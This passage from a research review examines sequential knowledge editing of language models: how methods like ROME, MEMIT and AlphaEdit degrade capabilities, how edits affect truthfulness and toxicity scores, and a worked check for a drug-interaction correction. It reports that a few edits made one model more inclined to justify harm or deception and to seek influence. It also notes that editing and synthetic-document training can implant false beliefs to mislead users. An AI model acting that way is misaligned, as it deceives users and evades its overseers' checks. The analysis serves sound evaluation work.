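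The exception is AlphaEdit, which confines each weight change to directions meant to preserve existing knowledge. The same model still scored 53.12 percent in mathematics after 100 edits, and its average on three broader benchmarks fell slightly, from 54.24 to 52.88 percent. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that weight-changing methods "consistently degrade core LLM capabilities" is too strong given this result.

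### What AlphaEdit preserves and what it doesn't

AlphaEdit's scores at the end of the full sequence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct need the unedited model beside them. SCR is the retrieval baseline.

| | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| ROME, MEMIT or MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
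| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

AlphaEdit's portability score of 8.58 is low but more than double the unedited model's, so the edits did carry over to a few of their consequences. The edited model reproduced about 69 percent of its new facts but correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions that required using them.

The locality score is harder to interpret because it depends on whether the original model knew the answer. A second check measured how often answers to unrelated questions still matched the original model's word for word. With AlphaEdit, 20.68 percent matched after a single edit and only 1.31 percent after the full sequence. The test is strict because a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. Even SCR, which changes no weights, matched on only 45.96 percent at the end, because the retrieved facts also affect how the model phrases unrelated answers.

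Ren and colleagues then added SCR's retrieval to models they had already edited. After the full sequence, the unedited model scored 46.4 on portability with retrieval, while the AlphaEdit model scored only 26.8. Reliability was nearly the same, at 84.4 and 81.9. The portability gap is better evidence of damage than the locality scores, because both models could look up the same facts but the edited one was much worse at reasoning from them. With ROME, retrieval no longer helped after 100 edits.

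One edit to the reasoning model suggests how an edit can fail in use. It made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth whose father is Oedipus. When asked about Eteocles' father, the edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then dropped the name and answered Clovis I, a Frankish king. The edit had changed the first word of the reasoning, but the final answer was neither the old fact nor the new one.

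AlphaEdit's stability also depends on the model and its settings. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, its reliability after a long sequence of edits was at or near zero. In a separate run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing one regularization setting from 1 to 10 raised its final reliability from 37.20 to 66.72 percent.

Retrieval has drawbacks too. With 100 stored facts, SCR took about twice as long to answer a question as the AlphaEdit model, although it needed no editing time, while AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit. SCR's reliability also fell as it stored more facts, from 97 percent with 10 to 84.4 percent with the full dataset.

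### A geometric explanation

Ren and colleagues examine the model's internal representations to find out why a small change to a few weights would affect unrelated abilities. At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B represents a piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers, which is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Across many texts, these points spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others.

To measure the spread, Ren and colleagues ran n = 100,000 text samples through the model and used a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions and gives each a singular value σ. The typical size of the model's own variation along a direction is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the representation by c along that direction, the relative change is

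R = √n |c| / σ

The shift is small compared with the model's normal variation when R is well below 1, and larger than that variation when R is above 1.

At layer 30, σ is about 4,922 for the strongest direction and 0.0000385 for the weakest. If an edit shifts the representation by 0.01 along each of these directions, R is about 0.0006 for the strongest and about 82,000 for the weakest. If repeated edits all push the same way along a weak direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

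The formula shows that weak directions are easy to swamp, but not that this harms the model. The weak directions may carry little that the model uses, and Ren and colleagues say they don't assume otherwise. For the explanation to hold, later layers must also respond badly to the distortion.

The evidence for that link is mixed. As edits accumulated, higher values of R went with lower reliability for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96), but there was no significant correlation for AlphaEdit. R and the damage also both tend to grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

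The comparison between methods fits the theory less well. At layer 30, a single edit with ROME or AlphaEdit pushed R above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions, while a MEND edit did so in only one. Yet MEND was the first to collapse, and AlphaEdit never did.

Some of these measurements also look doubtful. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute different weight changes, but each shifted layer 30 by an average of exactly 9.00, and the shifts at the next layer were only 0.53, 0.03 and 0.05. Three different edits are unlikely to produce the same average shift, so part of it may come from the measuring procedure.

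The movement of the strongest directions matches the collapse better. Ren and colleagues scored how closely the top ten stayed aligned with their original positions, where 1 means no movement. Under ROME, the score at layer 30 fell from 0.971 after 10 edits to 0.274 after 20 and 0.029 after 50, just as ROME's reliability collapsed. Under AlphaEdit, it was still 0.973 after 1,000 edits. This suggests that the collapse involves reorganisation of the whole representation, not only noise in its weakest parts.

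Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis that rests on specific assumptions. They write that weight editing may still work under carefully constrained conditions or with better regularization.

### Editors that survive 20,000 edits

Other recent methods appear to stay stable over very long sequences of edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, through 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 steps. Both methods use what Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalization. Before each update, the editor rescales the gradient using a mean and standard deviation tracked over all the edits so far. It then solves for a weight change, penalizing large ones. When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization, performance collapsed.

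Ma and colleagues also found that the editors did better on the second half of the sequence when they had already made the edits in the first half than when they started in the middle. They attribute this to the running statistics, which become more accurate as edits accumulate. Their method, StableEdit, therefore starts with a warm-up round of edits.

The analysis by Ma and colleagues also suggests a way around the problem that Ren and colleagues describe, whose worst case requires edits that keep pushing in the same direction. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, normalized updates become nearly perpendicular to one another and stay limited in size, so they should interfere less. They cannot directly verify one assumption, that the gradient statistics drift less and less over time, though their running estimates behaved that way.

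The two groups define success differently, however. Ma and colleagues require the model to recall the new facts, handle rephrased questions and behave as before on unrelated ones. Their definition omits portability, the measure on which AlphaEdit did so poorly while remaining stable. It also compares behaviour on unrelated questions with that of the model just before the latest update, not the original model, so small changes could add up over 200 steps. Ren and colleagues did not test UltraEdit, RLEdit or StableEdit. An editor could therefore meet Ma's definition through 20,000 edits and still leave a model that cannot reason from its new facts.

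Neither group's definitions specifically mention the other correct answers to an edited question, so these results also don't show whether the newer editors would do better on RoundEdit.

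## What the findings imply for correcting or controlling a model by editing

If developers could change one thing in a model without disturbing the rest, they might use editing to remove harmful answers, private details and prejudices as well as outdated facts. Li's publications mention such uses, but Li wrote all of them with others, so the views are shared.

### What Li and co-authors wrote about safety

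In the 2023 survey, Yao and colleagues, including Li, hoped that better editing could help align models with "the changing needs and values of users". They suggested it might suppress harmful language and erase private information, and might one day change a model's personality, opinions and beliefs. They also warned that someone with bad intentions could edit a model to produce harmful output.

In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues described editing as a way to "update, sanitize, or personalize" models. They called knowledge distortion "a severe issue" for updating a model's knowledge, and thought conflicts between edits might make models hallucinate more, or state falsehoods fluently.

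In their ICLR slides, Li and colleagues give examples of what a developer might want to fix. One model lacks the fact that Lionel Messi has won a World Cup. Another, asked which partner in a couple neglects the chores, names the man without any evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that "we do NOT fully understand knowledge structure in LLMs" and cannot yet edit that knowledge successfully.

Li's experiments measured how edits affect a model's factual knowledge, but not whether they change what it refuses to do. The evidence on safety behaviour therefore comes from other researchers.

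### Truthfulness and toxicity after many edits

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early and widely quoted warning that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. The first author is Qi Li of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), not Zhoubo Li. The team edited Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and let the edits accumulate.

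Their safety evaluation used two benchmarks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, here in multiple-choice form. In ToxiGen, the model classifies statements as toxic or harmless. The table shows the instruction-tuned Llama model's percentage accuracy on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Edits so far | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
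| ROME: TruthfulQA | 30.23 | 29.13 | 24.97 | 29.74 |
| ROME: MMLU | 45.16 | 44.16 | 27.00 | 0.07 |
| MEMIT: TruthfulQA | 30.23 | 29.99 | 28.15 | 24.72 |
| MEMIT: MMLU | 45.16 | 46.98 | 46.82 | 44.85 |
| MEND: TruthfulQA | 30.23 | 29.99 | 29.38 | 30.35 |
| MEND: MMLU | 45.16 | 47.29 | 47.28 | 47.31 |

After 50 edits with ROME, truthfulness had fallen by about five points, but general knowledge had fallen much further, so the decline was broad. After 100 edits, the model could answer hardly any exam questions, yet its TruthfulQA score had almost recovered. Qi Li and colleagues suggest that such recoveries reflect the disruption of the model's knowledge.

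ToxiGen has the same weakness. Several of the broken models scored exactly 56.67 or 43.33 percent. These figures add up to 100, as one would expect if a broken model gave every statement the same label. Making 100 ROME edits to the Mistral base model raised its score from 42.47 to 56.67 percent, which counts as an improvement in safety by this measure.

Better evidence comes from MEMIT, which after 100 edits had lowered the Llama model's TruthfulQA score by five and a half points while barely changing its MMLU score. Truthfulness can therefore decline before general ability does. MEND changed little even after 1,000 edits, although Ren and colleagues later saw it destroy newer models within 10 edits. The warning about dozens of edits therefore applies only to some methods and models.

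Some of the data also look unreliable. On the base Llama model, the TruthfulQA scores for ROME and for PMET, a method derived from MEMIT, are identical at all six edit counts up to 100, which suggests a copying error. Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model could become worse at spotting misconceptions and still decline to help with a crime.

### What ten edits did to a model's free answers

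Fixed benchmarks can only detect changes that their designers thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that looks for changes they didn't anticipate.

They made 10 successive ROME edits to the base version of Llama3-8B, using facts from ZsRE. The original and edited models then wrote short free-form answers to the same prompts, which were statements about personality and values, TruthfulQA questions, and the openings of Wikipedia sentences.

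For each group of related prompts, one language model read 20 answers from each version and proposed a description of how they differed. A second model, the judge, then received that description with new answers, one at a time, and estimated which version had written each. Pope and colleagues kept a description only if it helped the judge do better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

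They report the judge's performance as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a random answer from the original model as more typical of that model than a random answer from the edited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On average, 41 of 135 descriptions passed for the personality statements, about 37 of 50 for the sentence openings and about 13 of 15 for TruthfulQA. For comparison, 108 of the 135 passed when Pope and colleagues studied a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and none passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

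The clearest effect was that the edited model kept drifting to the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. Given sentence openings about actors, it often described them as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination, and the judge distinguished the two versions with an AUC of 0.877. The edits probably explain this, since one gave Tirana, the Albanian capital, as the place where the theatre director Abel Seyler died, and another used Tajikistan.

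The usual measures showed little of this drift. Reliability and generalization were both 98.3 percent, and accuracy on one-step inferences rose slightly, from 57.1 to 59.2 percent. Locality was 80.3 percent, which shows that something had changed but not what. The drift resembles knowledge distortion, but it affected answers about people unrelated to the edits, which Li's RoundEdit test would not have covered.

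Pope and colleagues also report a much weaker ethical drift, in which the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception and to favour gaining influence. The published example descriptions on these themes have AUCs between 0.58 and 0.61, meaning the judge ranked a pair of answers correctly about six times in ten. The same descriptions scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on prompts from other groups. When the models answered the personality statements with yes or no, the probability of agreement changed by only about 0.015 on average.

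There are other reasons for caution about the ethical result:

- A description often bundles several differences. The one about deception also mentions religious and psychological language, which could have been what the judge recognised.
- The outcome depends on the judge. The main judge confirmed an average of 29 descriptions per prompt collection, while two alternatives confirmed 14 and 17.
- All the results come from a single set of 10 edits, so a different set might have produced a different drift or none.

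The edited model was also a base model, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the study does not show that a few edits undo that training. It is good evidence that a few edits can shift a model's answers on unrelated subjects, but weak evidence that they make a model less ethical.

### Correcting facts that a model gets wrong

The case for editing depends on how well it corrects real mistakes, but many tests don't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that an unedited Llama2-7B already scored between 37 and 61 percent on three common editing datasets.

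To test whether editing corrects errors that models actually make, researchers asked three models questions based on Wikidata, kept the ones each model got wrong, and sampled about 2,000 errors per model. Each model's score on its sample was therefore zero before editing. One form of fine-tuning, FT-M, had scored at least 99.98 percent on older datasets with Llama2-7B, but it corrected only about 60 percent of these verified errors. The score of MEMIT, another editing method, fell similarly.

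The two best methods did not change the original weights. GRACE, which stores edits separately, corrected the most errors when the question had the same wording as the edit, but it made the model worse at other forms of the question, such as multiple choice. ICE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, was the only method that clearly helped with other forms, but it did poorly at keeping the model's answer correct when a user insisted that the answer was wrong. Most methods made the model less accurate on questions that required two to six steps of reasoning.

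Huang and colleagues removed every question with more than one correct answer, because such questions make it hard to decide whether a model is wrong. Li found knowledge distortion on this kind of question. Their results therefore show how often an edit repairs an error, but not whether the repair makes the model lose other correct answers.

### Correcting a tendency: invented software packages

Editing can also target a recurring error. Language models that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents BOUND, a method for reducing these false recommendations.

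BOUND first finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented package names over real ones. It then trains a small add-on for each, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original weights frozen. The training rewards real names, penalizes invented ones and discourages changes in the model's other predictions. The adapters take up about 731 kilobytes on average, and a developer who keeps them separate can remove them to restore the original model. This avoids the problem in Li's round edits, where a second edit failed to undo the first.

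Liu and colleagues edited three models using batches of 50 prompts that often led to invented package names. On those prompts, the share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 44.6 to 9.0 percent. On prompts not used for editing, it fell from 44.2 to 15.3 percent. The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. The rate dropped by 34.0 percent when the models wrote installation commands and by 12.8 percent when they wrote code.

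The comparison with other methods shows how easily a correction can appear to succeed. The results are percentages of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to new prompts, and an answer can contain both kinds of package.

| Method | At least one invented package | At least one real package |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| BOUND | 40.3 | 83.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.9 | 82.7 |
| MEMIT | 73.9 | 83.0 |
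| ROME | 15.9 | 1.5 |
| DINM | 3.9 | 25.9 |

Models edited with ROME or DINM gave the fewest answers with invented packages, but mainly because they stopped recommending packages. BOUND avoided this because its training also rewards real package names. When Liu and colleagues removed that part of the training, the average share of answers with a real package across the three models fell from 82.5 to 15.1 percent.

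Li's colleagues at Zhejiang designed DINM to make models less toxic. Liu and colleagues adapted it to a different task, so its failure there is weak evidence about how well it removes toxic language. The failure does suggest that any such use should include a test of whether the model still gives useful answers. Without one, researchers can't know whether a model produces less harmful text because it learned to avoid harm or because it lost the ability to answer.

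BOUND's success has limits too. Liu and colleagues check only whether a package exists, not whether it suits the task. And even with BOUND, two in five of Llama's answers to new prompts still included an invented package, so a programmer would need to check its suggestions before installing them.

### Does the model believe the correction?

An edited model may give the right answer without treating it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) measure "belief depth", which has three parts. The model should use the new fact in related contexts, such as a rough estimate that depends on it several steps later. It should stick to the fact when challenged or when examining its own answer. Its internal activations should represent the fact in the same way as facts it learned in ordinary training.

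Simple prompting and direct weight edits failed to implant facts deeply. Synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes documents consistent with the new fact and the developer trains the target model on them, often succeeded. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic world knowledge. These remained brittle, and their internal representations differed from those of genuine knowledge.

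Prompt-based methods scored well in earlier tests of portability, and a model can easily reason from a fact in the prompt. But Huang and colleagues also found that the model easily abandons that fact under pressure, which qualifies the earlier scores.

The exceptions may matter little to someone correcting a model, because a true correction usually fits with the rest of what the model knows. They matter more to someone controlling a model by giving it a convenient false belief. Making a model believe an edit more deeply does not rule out side effects, so a developer who trains on synthetic documents would still need to test the model on related facts.

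Someone could use the same editing tools to make a model mislead its users, as Yao and colleagues warned in 2023. Pope and colleagues' results suggest that such a change could be hard to notice, since differences that appeared in free answers barely showed up in answers to their yes-or-no questions.

### A worked example: correcting a medicine interaction

The following case is an invented illustration. A hospital's assistant wrongly names amoxicillin as the antibiotic that patients on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, should avoid. A correct answer is clarithromycin, which can raise simvastatin to levels that damage muscle. The developer makes this edit:

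(simvastatin, antibiotic to avoid, amoxicillin → clarithromycin)

Even if the edited model answers the direct question correctly, the developer should ask both it and the original model four more kinds of question before relying on it, and let them answer freely. Without the original model's answers, the developer could mistake an old weakness for damage from the edit.

1. **The reversed question.** Which cholesterol drug should a patient stop while taking clarithromycin? If the edited model does not name simvastatin, the correction works from one direction only, and a doctor who starts from the antibiotic gets no warning. A later edit about clarithromycin could then contradict this one without replacing it, as in Li's reverse edits. The developer could write the reversed fact into the model as well.

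2. **A linked inference.** Can a patient who takes Zocor start a course of Biaxin? These are brand names for simvastatin and clarithromycin. If the model says yes, it can repeat the correction but does not apply it. That may be more dangerous than the original error, because the direct question now suggests that someone has fixed the problem.

3. **The other true interactions.** Simvastatin also interacts dangerously with erythromycin, another antibiotic, with the antifungal itraconazole and with gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats. If the original model warned about these and the edited one does not, the edit has caused knowledge distortion and replaced one hazard with another. A slightly lower probability for "erythromycin" is not a failure in itself, but a missing warning is. Li's Multi-Label Edit might protect the interactions that the developer can list.

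4. **Unrelated refusals.** Does the model still refuse the harmful requests that it refused before, and still answer harmless ones? Li did not test refusals, but the check follows from the principle that an edit should leave unrelated behaviour alone. If the model now complies with harmful requests, the edit has weakened its safety training. If it refuses harmless ones, it may have become less useful in the way that ROME's edits suppressed package names. In either case the developer should reload the saved weights instead of making a second edit to reverse the first.

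Passing all four checks would clear the model only at the time of testing. Damage can appear late in a long series of edits, as it did with MEMIT, so the hospital would have to repeat the checks as it made more corrections.
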